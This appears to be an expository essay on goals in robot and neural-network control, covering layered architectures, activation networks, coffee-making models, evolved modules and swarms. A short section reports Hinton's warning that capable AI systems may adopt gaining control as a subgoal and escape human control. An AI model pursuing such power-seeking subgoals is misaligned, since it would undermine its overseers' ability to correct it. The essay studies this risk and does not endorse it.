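The controller runs fast feedback loops, such as following a wall. It keeps almost no memory, and what it keeps should expire soon, so that a false memory can do harm only briefly. Its routines must also detect their own failures so that the rest of the system can respond. The sequencer decides which of these routines should run and supplies settings such as a heading. It may use a record of past events, but it does not search through possible futures. That is the job of the deliberator, which does slow work such as planning a route. The robot may switch behaviors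 several times before the deliberator finishes.

Gat argues for this division on the grounds that stored information goes out of date. If a plan assumes that the last step worked when it did not, the robot may carry out the next step in the wrong place. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome", since somebody then has to chase the robot and press its emergency stop. A purely reactive robot has the opposite weakness, because it keeps no record of what it sensed a moment ago. When a smooth wall reflects a sonar pulse away from the sensor, the wall disappears from the readings and the robot may drive into it.

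Gat's example is Alfred, a robot with a ring of twelve sonars that competed in two events at a robot contest in 1993. In the first, it had to leave a furnished office through a door that could be in any of three places, then cross an area full of boxes. Alfred needed no planning for this. The sequencer pointed the robot at each possible door in turn and moved on to the next if the robot had not got out within a time limit.

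The second event was to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it to a given place. Alfred had a map but no information about its own position on it. It found a wall, followed it and recorded each turn, while the deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the map until only one position fitted. The deliberator then planned routes between the places to search and to the delivery point. Alfred had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot, so somebody had to tell it when it was close to the pot. Alfred took second place in the first event and was the only robot to complete the second.

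One person wrote all the code specific to the contest in three days. The deliberator used the delivery location as data for planning, so sending Alfred to another part of the maze would have required changing only that location. A different kind of task needed new instructions in the sequencer but no changes to the controller. Whatever the task, one routine in the controller was always running and halted the robot whenever an obstacle was too close, much as Shakey's reflexes had done.

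In a way, this architecture is Shakey with better reflexes. But Gat would say that the planner was now "trivial and uninteresting", an exhaustive search of a small map, because the other two layers had taken over everything that made planning hard.

### Goals as sources of activation

Maes also wanted goals that could change, but without a planner to pursue them. *How to Do the Right Thing* (Maes, 1989) proposed a network of modules that excite and inhibit each other until one is active enough to act. *Adaptive Action Selection* (Maes, 1991) describes each module by its conditions and expected effects, much as Shakey's planner STRIPS described an action. Each goal has a numerical strength. In one of her examples, a robot has a goal of strength 40 to sand a board and a goal of strength 90 to spray-paint itself.

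Suppose this robot has one free hand, with the board and a paint sprayer both within reach. At each step, activation enters the network from two sources. Every condition that currently holds adds some to the modules that require it (say 10 units), and every goal adds some to the modules that would achieve it (say its full strength). A module that cannot run yet then passes a fraction of its activation, say half, back to any module that could supply what it is missing. Apart from the goal strengths, these numbers are invented, and the example leaves out inhibition, decay and the activation that modules pass forward. After one step the totals are:

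| Module | From conditions | From goals | Passed back to it | Total | Can it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sand the board | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | No, board not in hand |
| Paint itself | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 | No, sprayer not in hand |
| Pick up the board | 20 | 0 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
| Pick up the sprayer | 20 | 0 | 45 | 65 | Yes |

If the threshold for acting is 50, the robot picks up the sprayer. The painting module can then run, and it has plenty of activation, so the robot paints itself. Nothing in the network contains the two-step plan. Swapping the strengths of the two goals also swaps the totals for picking up the sprayer and the board, so the robot reaches for the board instead.

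The goals in such a network are explicit, because a person can read them as a list of facts with numbers attached, and changing a number can change what the robot does. But the goals control the robot's actions less strictly than they did in Shakey, because five global settings also affect the choice of action, including how much the goals count compared with the present situation. If the situation counts for enough, changing a goal may make no difference.

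Maes found these settings hard to choose by hand, since adjusting one affected the others. The networks also sometimes got stuck, either repeating actions without progress or doing nothing. She therefore added a second network of nine modules that monitored the first and adjusted its settings. She reports that it reached satisfactory values fairly quickly in every experiment, but she counted values as satisfactory once none of the second network's modules were triggered any longer. This shows only that the first network had stopped doing what the second was built to correct.

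### A simulated animal

In an independent test at Edinburgh, Tyrrell (1993, *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*) created a simulated world to compare ways of choosing actions. A small male animal has to find water and three kinds of food, escape from two kinds of predator, keep clean, avoid hazards such as cliffs and get back to its den by nightfall. It often misperceives anything not right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies.

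Tyrrell built four versions of Maes's network for this animal. The best averaged between 0.16 and 0.43 matings across four variants of the animal's world, so most of the animals never mated.

Tyrrell traced the failure to how activation spreads from goals. In Maes's design, it goes first to the module that satisfies the goal, such as eating, and reaches preparatory modules, such as approaching food, only through that one. This causes trouble when an animal is standing on food but some way from water, and is about equally hungry and thirsty. It can't drink yet, so the drinking module sends activation back to "approach water", which sends some forward again, and the two keep raising each other's activation. It can already eat, so the eating module has no such loop with "approach food". Tyrrell calculated for a simple case that the preparatory module overtakes the useful one within five cycles,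 which makes the animal walk away from its food.

Maes replied that Tyrrell had used one environment and task, and that nobody can rank such mechanisms without specifying the conditions they are meant for. That is fair, and Tyrrell acknowledged Maes's reports that the network does well on problems more like planning. But he expected the feedback loop to cause trouble wherever several goals compete and many actions are possible, which would include most of a household robot's tasks.

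### Parallel preferences against an ordered list

Tyrrell recommended his own extension of a controller designed by Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton. Its nodes form a hierarchy and are all active all the time. Needs and perceptions feed in at the top and sides, each node passes weighted preferences to the nodes below it, and nothing is decided until the preferences reach the individual actions. This allows compromises. If there is food to the north and northeast and a predator to the west, the controller may select a step northeast even though it isn't the best step for any single need.

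Joanna Bryson thought the drawbacks of this much parallelism outweighed the benefits. In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, she put her own controller, Edmund, into Tyrrell's world and compared it with his original code. Edmund has an ordered list of drives. In every cycle, it selects the highest-ranked drive whose trigger is present, runs the highest-ranked step available within that drive, and ignores the rest. Fleeing from predators ranks first and mating second, followed by going home when it is late in the day, looking around, using food and water, and sleeping. After going home or looking around runs, that drive drops out for at least five cycles so that the drives below it can run.

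Both of these controllers have goals, because each has components for hunger, safety and reproduction. The experiment therefore compares two ways of arbitrating between goals.

Bryson began with a controller that only pursued mates. It lived less than half a day on average but scored slightly over 2.0, several times as much as Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. Adding the other drives brought Edmund to about 65 percent of the parallel controller's score. Bryson then watched the animal step by step and fixed problems such as freezing in front of cats, which killed it, and wandering too far to find its den. Finally, she tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 runs, retested the most successful sets and kept the best, which raised the average score by a quarter.

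The final comparison covered 6,600 trials. Bryson also ran both controllers in versions of the four worlds with much less food. The average numbers of matings were:

| World | Edmund | Parallel controller | Edmund, scarce food | Parallel controller, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 (altered perception) | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 (poorer navigation) | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
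| Variant 3 (altered movement) | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

All eight differences are statistically significant, but they do not all favor the same controller. With normal food, Edmund has a modest advantage in three worlds, and the parallel controller has a larger one in the third variant. Averaged over the four worlds, the scores are 8.51 and 8.31, a difference that Bryson reports is not significant. In the simulator's code, she found that activities such as mating and running used much less energy in the third variant. She guessed that her animal was wasting time on grazing and changed it accordingly, but it still lost.

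The results with scarce food are more convincing. Edmund scored 71 percent higher in the standard world, and averaged over the four worlds it scored 8.3 to the parallel controller's 6.1. Bryson apparently did not retune either controller for these worlds, which matters because she had tuned Edmund in Tyrrell's simulator with his score as a target. She acknowledges the advantage of going second. (One oddity is that Edmund mated more often with scarce food than with plentiful food in the second variant, which she does not explain.)

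The two controllers also differed greatly in size. Edmund had 72 parts: 20 primitive actions, 22 sensing routines, 7 prioritized groups of steps and 23 fixed sequences. The parallel controller had 339 nodes. Edmund had 26 numerical thresholds, all but six of which took one of four standard values. The parallel controller had 264 weights. Most were 1 or −1, but the other 75 took 37 different values.

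Being able to read Edmund's list may matter more for control than the scores. A person can see from the list that a detected predator will interrupt courtship, but would have to work through the parallel controller's weights for that situation to get the same answer. Bryson counted matings and did not test whether people could predict or redirect either animal, so this advantage is an inference from the design.

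### What long-used designs had in common

Around the same time, Bryson surveyed architectures that researchers had used for years, reasoning that features which survive a lot of use are probably worth having. She covered four groups: behavior-based systems, layered systems like Gat's, systems organized around beliefs, desires and intentions, and two long-running models of human thinking, Soar and ACT-R. She concluded that all of them had been moving towards the same three features: modules, some kind of hierarchy for choosing actions, and a separate way of monitoring the surroundings in parallel so that something urgent could interrupt.

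Explicit goals are not on her list. But she describes several cases in which engineers using Brooks's approach quietly dropped its restrictions on memory, and in one of them they stored a goal. Polly, a robot that gave tours of the MIT laboratory, kept its current destination in a variable that the whole program could read. It also stored whether it was giving a tour and where the tour had started. Polly needed this information to finish a tour it had begun, and could not get it by looking at the corridor in front of it.

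Bryson admits that a useless feature can spread because it belongs to a popular system, and that popular systems can lack something useful. Her own architecture, Edmund, also has all three of the features she recommends. Still, groups that started from quite different positions changed their architectures in similar ways, including some that had at first rejected hierarchy altogether.

None of these comparisons used a single robot with two controllers that differed only in whether they had an explicit goal. Tooth and Alfred had different bodies, tasks and programmers, and Bryson's two animals both had goals. There is good evidence that robots without a changeable goal take a lot of work to retarget, since that follows almost directly from how their programs work. The evidence that leaving out the goal makes a robot safer or more reliable is much weaker, because the robots with the best records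 also had the easiest jobs.

### Vacuum cleaners and written instructions

Maes used an autonomous vacuuming robot as an example of an agent before such machines were on sale. In 2002 iRobot, which Brooks had co-founded, began selling the Roomba. The early models had no map. They moved in spirals, followed walls and turned away from obstacles, and doing this for long enough usually left the floor fairly clean. Vacuuming suits reactive control because the job never changes and missing a patch of carpet does little harm. But an owner who wanted only the kitchen cleaned had to put the robot in the kitchen and shut the door.

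Many later robot vacuums build a map and let the owner choose a room in a phone app, so they have an explicit goal. They also keep the reactive part. Sensors facing the floor stop the machine at the top of the stairs, whichever room the owner has chosen.

In newer research robots, engineers often put the goal back in as a sentence. OpenVLA, which Kim, Pertsch, Karamcheti and colleagues released in 2024, is a neural network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movement without a separate planner. It combines a language model of about seven billion parameters with networks that process images, and its developers trained it on about 970,000 recorded demonstrations by real robots. For each image, the network produces seven values that specify how to move and turn the robot's hand and whether to close the gripper. Each value is one of 256 steps, so the network can produce movements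 the way a language model produces words. It then receives a new image and repeats the process.

Figure, which makes humanoid robots, went back to something like Gat's division of labor in its Helix system (2025). A large network interprets the images and the instruction several times a second, while a much smaller one controls the body 200 times a second.

The sentence given to such a robot looks like the one that Shakey's operator typed. It is separate from the rest of the system, anyone can read it, and replacing it takes seconds. But it counts as an explicit goal only if the network uses it to choose actions. Fei and colleagues tested this in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) by varying simulated household tasks one factor at a time for OpenVLA and several newer models. Modest changes, for example to the camera's position or the robot's starting posture, could cut success rates from 95 percent to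 below 30. Changing the wording of the instruction had little effect, and further experiments suggested that this was because the models tended to ignore the instruction completely.

A robot can learn to ignore its instructions if a scene nearly always comes with the same task during training, because the image alone is then enough to determine the right movements. Such a robot would appear to obey in any demonstration where the instruction fitted the scene. Testing whether it can be retargeted requires leaving the objects in place and giving a different instruction.

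## Simulated neural networks: action without stored goals

OpenVLA and the other robot controllers that tend to ignore their instructions are neural networks, which psychologists were already studying in the 1980s under the name of connectionism. The early networks were tiny by comparison. Researchers could damage them, switch a goal signal on and off, or trace the activity of every unit, and repeat the experiment as often as they liked.

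### Units, weights and errors

Each unit in a network has an activation, a single number, and each connection has a weight, which can be positive or negative. A unit multiplies each activation it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a fixed range to get its own activation. Suppose two units, both with an activation of 1, feed a third through weights of 2 and −1. The sum is 1, and a common squeezing function, 1/(1 + e^(−sum)), turns it into about 0.73. Input units get their activations from outside the network, output units determine the response, and hidden units lie in between.

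Learning changes the weights. In back-propagation, a training program compares the network's output with the correct one and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this for thousands of examples. The finished network runs without the training program or any measure of error.

Training only requires a network to produce the right outputs, so no single unit has to represent a goal. A pattern across many hidden units can keep track of the task instead. A unit could still come to represent a goal during training, so finding out whether one has requires inspecting the network.

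### Three units and an energy

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network whose behavior one can work out by hand. Every unit is in state +1 or −1, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. The units update one at a time. Each adds up the weighted states of the others, then switches to +1 if the sum is positive, switches to −1 if it is negative, and keeps its current state if it is zero.

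Take three units with weights w12 = 1, w13 = −1 and w23 = −1. Hopfield assigned a number called energy to each state of the whole network:

E = −(w12·s1·s2 + w13·s1·s3 + w23·s2·s3)

In the state (+1, −1, +1), the terms in the brackets are −1, −1 and +1, so E = 1. If unit 1 updates, it receives 1 × (−1) + (−1) × (+1) = −2 and switches to −1. The state is now (−1, −1, +1), all three terms are +1, and E = −3. Unit 2 receives −2 and unit 3 receives +2, whose signs match their current states, so the network stays there. This state is an attractor, and two other starting states also lead to it. Three others lead to its mirror image, (+1, +1, −1), which also has E = −3.

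An observer who treats lowering E as the network's goal will predict correctly, since no update in a Hopfield network can raise E. But no unit computes E or receives it. When a unit changes state, E changes by minus the product of that change and the unit's input, here −(−2 × −2) = −4, and the updating rule ensures that the change in E is never positive. E is therefore an observer's summary of what the units do locally. Larger networks also often settle in a state even though another has lower energy, because reaching the other would mean passing through states with higher energy. A ridge can likewise keep the marble in the bowl from reaching the lowest point.

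The outcome is at most an implicit goal, and changing it means changing the weights. A designer can still choose the weights for a purpose. In 1985 Hopfield and David Tank set the weights of a network so that low-energy states corresponded to short tours of a list of cities. The designers wanted a short tour, and they encoded that purpose across all the connections.

### Coffee and tea

Making a cup of coffee is a better test because it takes many steps in the right order. Most psychologists had explained such routines with a hierarchy, in which a node for making coffee activates nodes for adding sugar or cream, which in turn activate single movements. In a model that Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published in 2000, goal nodes also controlled the flow of activation from one level to the next.

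Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, tried to do the same job without any such nodes. Their simulated network had inputs for the features of the object it was looking at and the object it was holding, 50 hidden units, and 19 possible actions, such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". It was recurrent, meaning the hidden pattern from each step was also an input at the next step, and this was its only memory.

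The training set contained four versions of making coffee and two of making tea. The coffee versions differed in whether the sugar went in before or after the cream and whether it came from a packet or a bowl. One version of the coffee task had 37 steps. The training set also contained 267 single-step examples of actions that were physically possible in various situations. In half of the coffee and tea examples, an input unit for "coffee" or "tea" was active on the first step and then switched off.

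After 20,000 passes through this material, the network completed 300 test runs without an error. In the 100 runs where it received no instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times. The instruction unit is arguably an explicit goal, but only for one step. After that, the network had to use its hidden pattern to keep track of the task.

It did this through small differences in its hidden patterns. Adding sugar involves the same actions and sights in both tasks, and the patterns were nearly the same too, but those for coffee were slightly displaced from those for tea. At the end of the sugar routine, this displacement determined whether the network went on to the cream. A similar displacement recorded whether the cup already contained sugar, which the network could not see.

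Botvinick and Plaut then added random noise to the hidden units after every step. With a little noise, the network made mistakes like those of absent-minded people. It added sugar twice, left it out, or put cream in the tea, which it had never done in training. Most errors came at the transition between two subtasks, and the misplaced subtask was usually complete and correct. The network was also more likely to put cream in tea if coffee had been more common in training. The odds were 0.02 if tea had been five times as common as coffee, 0.07 if they had been equally common, and 0.15 if coffee had been five times as common.

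As noise increased, the routines broke into fragments and a growing share of the errors were omissions. Patients with action disorganization syndrome, a condition that can follow brain damage, show the same trend. Cooper and Shallice's hierarchy had reproduced many kinds of human error but not this trend, and it needed special additions to reproduce the error of repeating a whole subtask after doing something else in between.

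In the network, noise in the middle of a subtask caused more errors at the next transition than the same noise near the end, because the patterns for "sugar added" and "no sugar yet" were most alike halfway through. Botvinick and Bylsma (2005) confirmed this new prediction by repeatedly interrupting people who were making coffee. The confirmation is better evidence for the network than a good fit to known errors, but it concerns how people keep their place in a routine and doesn't show that they have no goals.

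The network kept sipping until the cup was empty and used the sugar packet and the sugar bowl interchangeably, which Botvinick and Plaut describe as behavior that appears goal-directed. But in training the cup was always empty after two sips, and the examples included both ways of adding sugar. Neither result shows that the network could find a new way to reach an outcome or adjust its actions when the outcome's location changed.

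### Putting the goals back

Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, compared the two models and ran further simulations. They concluded that goals must be explicit and play a causal part in behavior to account for its flexibility. For example, the goal of having sugar in the coffee groups together all the ways of getting it there, so a person who finds the bowl empty can use a packet, even if the task has never involved packets before. The person can also use the goal to check the result. If the packet spills on the table, the goal is unmet because the coffee is still unsweetened.

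The noisy network had no such check. In one run that Botvinick and Plaut report, it opened the sugar bowl, picked up the spoon, stirred the coffee without adding any sugar and went on to the cream. Because learned sequences act as attractors, it had recovered in the sense that it was following a familiar routine again, but it never went back to add the sugar.

Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, called the critique careful and constructive, but replied that it mistook superficial details of implementation for fundamental problems. Their earlier paper had already given a partial answer on substitution, saying that networks of this kind can learn that two sequences are equivalent and swap them in combinations that were not in training. The evidence was partly an unpublished observation by Botvinick, so it is hard to know how general this ability is. Evidence from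 people somewhat favors the critics. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* describes two experiments in which people adapted routine procedures to changed circumstances quite readily, and what they did depended on more than how often steps had occurred together.

Both sides made concessions. Botvinick and Plaut had accepted from the start that people sometimes use explicit goals, and had suggested adding units to their network to represent desired states. They also thought that planning and correcting errors would probably need extra parts, such as one that predicts the results of actions. They firmly claimed only that routine behavior does not always depend on goals.

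Cooper moved towards networks that learn. In *A connectionist approach to modelling the flexible control of routine activities*, Ruh, Cooper and Mareschal (2009) faulted earlier models for lacking either a learning mechanism or a link to deliberate control. Cooper's own hierarchy was among those that did not learn. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* had proposed training a network by reward, because the coffee network's training was implausible and its design did not explain why human behavior is goal-directed.

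In 2014 Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal published the goal circuit model, a recurrent network with goal units. Along with each action, the network produces a pattern over the goal units, which it receives as input at the next step. A well-practiced routine can run by itself, but a separate, deliberate system can change the goal units partway through. This seems a sensible compromise. The coffee network shows that a fixed routine doesn't need a stored goal, but only the goal circuit model has an obvious place to change the routine halfway.

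### The same robot with and without a goal

In *Towards Planning*, Meeden (1994) tested the same simulated robot with and without a goal signal, a comparison the robot builders had not made. The robot moved left or right along a line ten units long, with a light in the middle. It had a touch sensor on each side, a light sensor, and a recurrent network with only two hidden units. Its task was to approach the light, move away until it was near a wall, and repeat. The training program punished it for touching a wall, standing still or moving the wrong way.

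Some networks had a constant goal input, which was +1 for approaching the light and −1 for avoiding it. Others received this signal for just one step whenever the goal changed, and a third group never received it. Meeden trained twenty networks of each kind for 30,000 actions. The percentages of actions that earned punishment afterwards were:

| Goal signal | Average | Best network | Worst network |
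|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37.2 | 6.6 | 96.5 |
| One step only | 11.3 | 1.7 | 64.7 |
| None | 15.6 | 11.6 | 26.2 |

On average, networks with a constant goal signal did worse than networks with no goal. Meeden examined the weights and found that, early in training, a typical network with a constant signal linked one goal to moving left and the other to moving right. After that, it made almost no use of the light sensor. This worked until a long step carried the robot past the light. The "approach" signal stayed on and kept driving the robot in the same direction, so it hit the wall, backed off and hit it again indefinitely. With a one-step signal, a robot that overshot the light could touch the wall and then travel back to the light.

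The networks without a goal signal drove back and forth between the walls, passing the light on every trip. This made them the most consistent group, but only because the task kept alternating. If Meeden had wanted the robot to stay beside the light, these networks would have had no goal input to change. Even the networks with a goal input could have switched only between the two goals in their training.

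Meeden's networks relied on the goal and neglected the light, which is almost the reverse of the problem with robots that ignore their instructions. In both cases, the network learned to use whichever signal was enough during training, and the failure appeared only when that signal was no longer enough.

Meeden later used a physical robot called Carbot. One network developed a goal-like hidden unit even though it had no goal input. The simulated task suggests how this could happen. In that task, the goal changed whenever the light reading crossed a certain level, so a network with some memory could keep track of the current phase. Testing whether Carbot's unit guided its behavior would require setting the unit by hand and seeing whether the robot changed course.

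### Modules without names

Nolfi (1996), in *Using emergent modularity to develop control systems for mobile robots*, also wanted to know what training would produce if the designer left more of the structure open. The robot was a Khepera, a wheeled machine 55 millimeters across with a small gripper. It had to clear an arena by picking up cylinders and dropping them over the wall. A person would naturally describe this job as four steps: looking for a cylinder, picking it up, finding a wall and letting go.

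Nolfi compared five network designs. In one, he assigned one module to when the gripper was empty and another to when it was full. Another design had two competing modules for each of its four outputs (left wheel, right wheel, picking up and releasing), with no roles assigned in advance. He bred the networks in simulation for 1,000 generations. In each generation, he kept the best 20 of 100 networks, made five copies of each and randomly changed about 1 percent of the bits that encoded their weights.

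Nolfi did this ten times for each design and tried the best network from every run on the real robot. Seven of the ten networks with open-ended modules cleared all five cylinders without a mistake. For each of the other designs, including the one he had divided up by hand, one or two of the ten networks did so.

The successful modules did not correspond to anything in the description of the job. One of the best robots used a single module for three of its outputs and switched between two only for the right wheel. It used both while looking for cylinders, approaching them, avoiding them and looking for a wall. The switch depended on an object's approximate position. One module took over when an object was within about 30 millimeters and not too far to the side, over a wider area for walls than for cylinders. Nolfi's explanation is that a robot often can't tell a wall from a cylinder, and much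 of the time it doesn't need to, because the same movement suits both.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to control a robot by finding its "search" module and switching it off. The engineers who built Brooks's robots knew what each layer was for because they had designed it. Nolfi could read every weight in his network, but to find out what its modules did, he still had to map its responses to thousands of combinations of object, angle and distance. The robot also had no stored instruction to clear the arena. Nolfi had bred the networks using a score that rewarded clearing it, so to get a different result he would have had to change the score and breed new networks.

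### Damage and prediction

Leading connectionists David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues argued in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986) that networks have the advantage of graceful degradation. Many units share each piece of knowledge, so losing a few units should make performance a little worse without wiping out any one ability.

The coffee network partly supports this. Botvinick and Plaut counted actions that did not belong to any completed subtask. As they raised the noise variance from 0.1 to 0.5 in equal steps, the share of such actions went from 1 percent to 3, 11, 42 and 58 percent. Performance did not collapse suddenly, although the share rose steeply between the third and fourth levels.

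Mild damage may be harder for an operator to handle, because the mistakes look competent. When the network added sugar a second time, its hidden pattern had usually drifted towards the "no sugar yet" pattern several steps earlier, while it was still adding cream correctly. An operator watching only its actions would have had no warning, but could have seen the error coming by comparing its hidden units with the two reference patterns.

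Graceful degradation also says nothing about unusual situations. Meeden's networks were undamaged when they got stuck against a wall.

Paul Smolensky was more cautious about prediction. In *On the Proper Treatment of Connectionism* (1988), he argued that descriptions in terms of goals, beliefs and rules are only approximately true of a network, and that the exact laws apply to the activity of its units. He compared this to how Newton's physics approximates quantum physics. Rumelhart, Smolensky, McClelland and Hinton had taken a similar view of schemata, the mental outlines of familiar activities. They wrote, in a passage that Botvinick and Plaut quote, that "Schemata are not 'things'" but emerge from many simple elements when needed.

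On this view, someone who describes the coffee network as making tea will usually predict its next action correctly, and will be wrong exactly when noise has pushed it towards coffee. A more accurate prediction requires measuring the units or running the network. That was easy with 50 hidden units, but knowing the exact laws helps less when a network has billions of weights and nobody knows the next input.

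### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known objection to connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They pointed out that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this property systematicity. It follows naturally if thoughts have parts that can be rearranged, as sentences do. A network, however, could learn to represent one of these thoughts and not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionists either cannot explain systematicity or must build a network that carries out operations on symbols, in which case the explanation comes from the symbols.

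This point about thought in general also matters for giving a machine a new goal. Shakey's planner could work with a goal formula that nobody had typed before. The coffee network had no equivalent, so when Botvinick and Plaut wanted it to serve three customers, who took zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar respectively, they added three input units and retrained it. Even then, there was no way to ask for three spoonfuls. Retraining can also make a network lose an old task unless the trainer keeps mixing examples of it with examples of the new one.

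Smolensky replied that patterns of activation can have parts. In his scheme, each word and each role in a sentence has its own list of numbers. Multiplying every number in a word's list by every number in a role's list binds the word to the role, and adding the bound pairs gives a pattern for the whole sentence. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the lover's role be (1, 0) and the loved one's (0, 1). "John loves Mary" then becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "Mary loves John" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). If the lists contain no zeros, every unit takes part in representing every word.

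Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the parts of such a pattern are not really present in it the way words are present in a sentence, so they cannot cause anything. In the same year David Chalmers trained a network to turn compressed patterns for active sentences into patterns for passive ones without first unpacking the words. His result showed that a network can use structure in a distributed pattern, but it did not show that networks in general must be systematic, which was what Fodor and Pylyshyn had asked for.

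Later experiments tested whether networks could learn to combine familiar words in new ways. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in 2018 that recurrent networks that had learned commands such as "walk twice", but had learned "jump" only on its own, almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 they trained a different kind of network on a long series of small tasks, each with its own made-up words to combine, and it then combined new words about as well as people did. Networks can therefore acquire this ability, but Fodor and Pylyshyn were right that having a network does not guarantee it. An operator would need to test new combinations of instructions before relying on them.

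### Hinton's warning

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop back-propagation and co-wrote the passage on schemata, has become one of the best-known people to warn about where such networks may lead. In his Romanes Lecture at Oxford in February 2024, he argued that AI systems will be more effective if they can create their own subgoals, intermediate aims that help them complete a task. Gaining more control is a useful subgoal for almost any task, so he expects capable systems to adopt it even if nobody intends them to. He shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics with Hopfield, and said in his banquet speech that we have no idea whether we can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves.

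The small networks described here cannot test the argument in Hinton's lecture, which is about systems that can plan over many steps and notice what would help. The coffee network could not invent a step that its training had never included, let alone seek control of its surroundings. Some of today's language models fit Hinton's description far better.

But his warning fits what he and his colleagues wrote in 1986. If an organized routine can emerge from connection weights without anyone storing it, a subgoal might too, so a designer who left out the goal units could not conclude that the trained network has no goals. Carbot's network developed a goal-like unit even though its designer had deliberately given it no goal signal. That unit tracked a task the training had imposed, which is very different from a subgoal that nobody wanted. Researchers have since had to look for goals inside much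 larger networks.

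## Swarms and self-organizing systems: experiments on order without a controller

The coffee-making network tracked its place in a routine through small differences across fifty hidden units, which made it hard to tell what any one unit contributed. No single robot produces a swarm's behavior either, but the robots are separate machines that researchers can film, count and deliberately break.

### Ten robots and a beacon

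Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, used ten e-pucks, small wheeled robots with a ring of eight infrared sensors. The robots had to travel as a group to an infrared beacon. They all followed the same rules:

- If another robot or an obstacle comes too close, turn away from it.
- If 2.5 seconds have passed since the last such turn, head for the middle of the swarm. (Each robot flashes, and its neighbors estimate where the middle is from which of their sensors detect flashing.)
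- While light from the beacon falls on the robot, count other robots as too close at a slightly greater distance.

The beacon sensor registers only light or no light, so no robot can locate the beacon. Suppose it is to the east. The robots on the eastern edge are in the light and shade the ones behind them. When a lit robot and a shaded one approach each other, the lit one turns away first, which usually takes it east, while the shaded one can keep following. If the lit robot then meets no other robot for a few seconds, it heads back to the group. Many such encounters shift the whole swarm east, at about 12 centimeters a minute. The swarm needs at least five working robots to move this way.

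The swarm is goal-directed in a limited way. It gets past a dead robot in its path. It should also turn if the beacon is moved, because different robots would then be in the light, though Bjerknes and Winfield describe no such trial. The robots store no destination that could be edited, but anyone with a suitable lamp could redirect all ten at once.

### A robot that half fails

Researchers often assumed that swarms are robust because they have many interchangeable members and no leader to lose. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this by making robots fail and timing how long the others took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure.

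| Failure | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 |
| One robot completely dead | 387 |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279, but the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A robot that fails completely is only an obstacle to the others, but one that loses only its motors keeps flashing, which attracts its neighbors and holds the swarm back. Even in the six successful runs with two such robots, up to three healthy ones stayed behind with them. Similarly, a faulty layer in one of Brooks's robots could do more harm by sending bad commands than by sending none.

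Adding robots makes this worse, according to a model that Bjerknes and Winfield built from their trials. A larger swarm is wider and also slower, so the time it needs to leave a broken robot behind grows in proportion to its size, by about 88 seconds per robot. They assumed that each robot breaks down once every eight hours on average, and that the swarm copes if no more than a tenth of its members fail during that time. For a swarm of N robots, the chance of coping is

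R = Σ (N choose i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i), summed from i = 0.9N to N

where p is the chance that one robot keeps working for the whole period. Putting their numbers into the formula gives:

| Robots | Recovery time (minutes) | Failures to expect | Failures it can absorb | Chance of coping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 0.3 | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 | 1.2 | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 | 4.6 | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 147 | 26 | 10 | under 0.1% |

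If the robots ran for 24 hours between failures, a swarm of 70 would do about as well as 20 do here. But these trials used no more than ten robots, and the rule about a tenth of the members may not hold for larger groups, so I trust the direction of the result more than the percentages.

The trials refute the claim that swarms are robust by default. Bjerknes and Winfield concluded that swarms need something like an immune system, in which working robots detect faulty ones and deal with them. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) also calls an active approach essential. In almost all the cases it tested, fixing faults before they hindered the swarm worked at least as well as reacting to them.

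### Language models agree on a letter

Groups of far more capable members can also produce outcomes that none of them is pursuing. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, set up groups of 24 agents running the same language model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its own last five rounds. Its instructions were to maximize its own points, so it had an explicit goal. But the instructions did not mention a group, and nothing rewarded agreement among all 24.

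Groups of agents from every model still settled on a single letter, and groups of 200 did too. Some letters won more often than others, even with models whose agents had no significant preference on their first turn.

The experimenters traced this in a version with only two letters, Q and M. Agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 percent of the time on their first turn, which is consistent with chance. By their third turn they chose it 56.3 percent of the time, because they treated the two letters differently after failing. Agents that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, went back to M 85 percent of the time. When the order was reversed, they went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. As M became more common, playing it succeeded more often, and the group moved towards it. Testing single agents with no history would not have revealed the bias.

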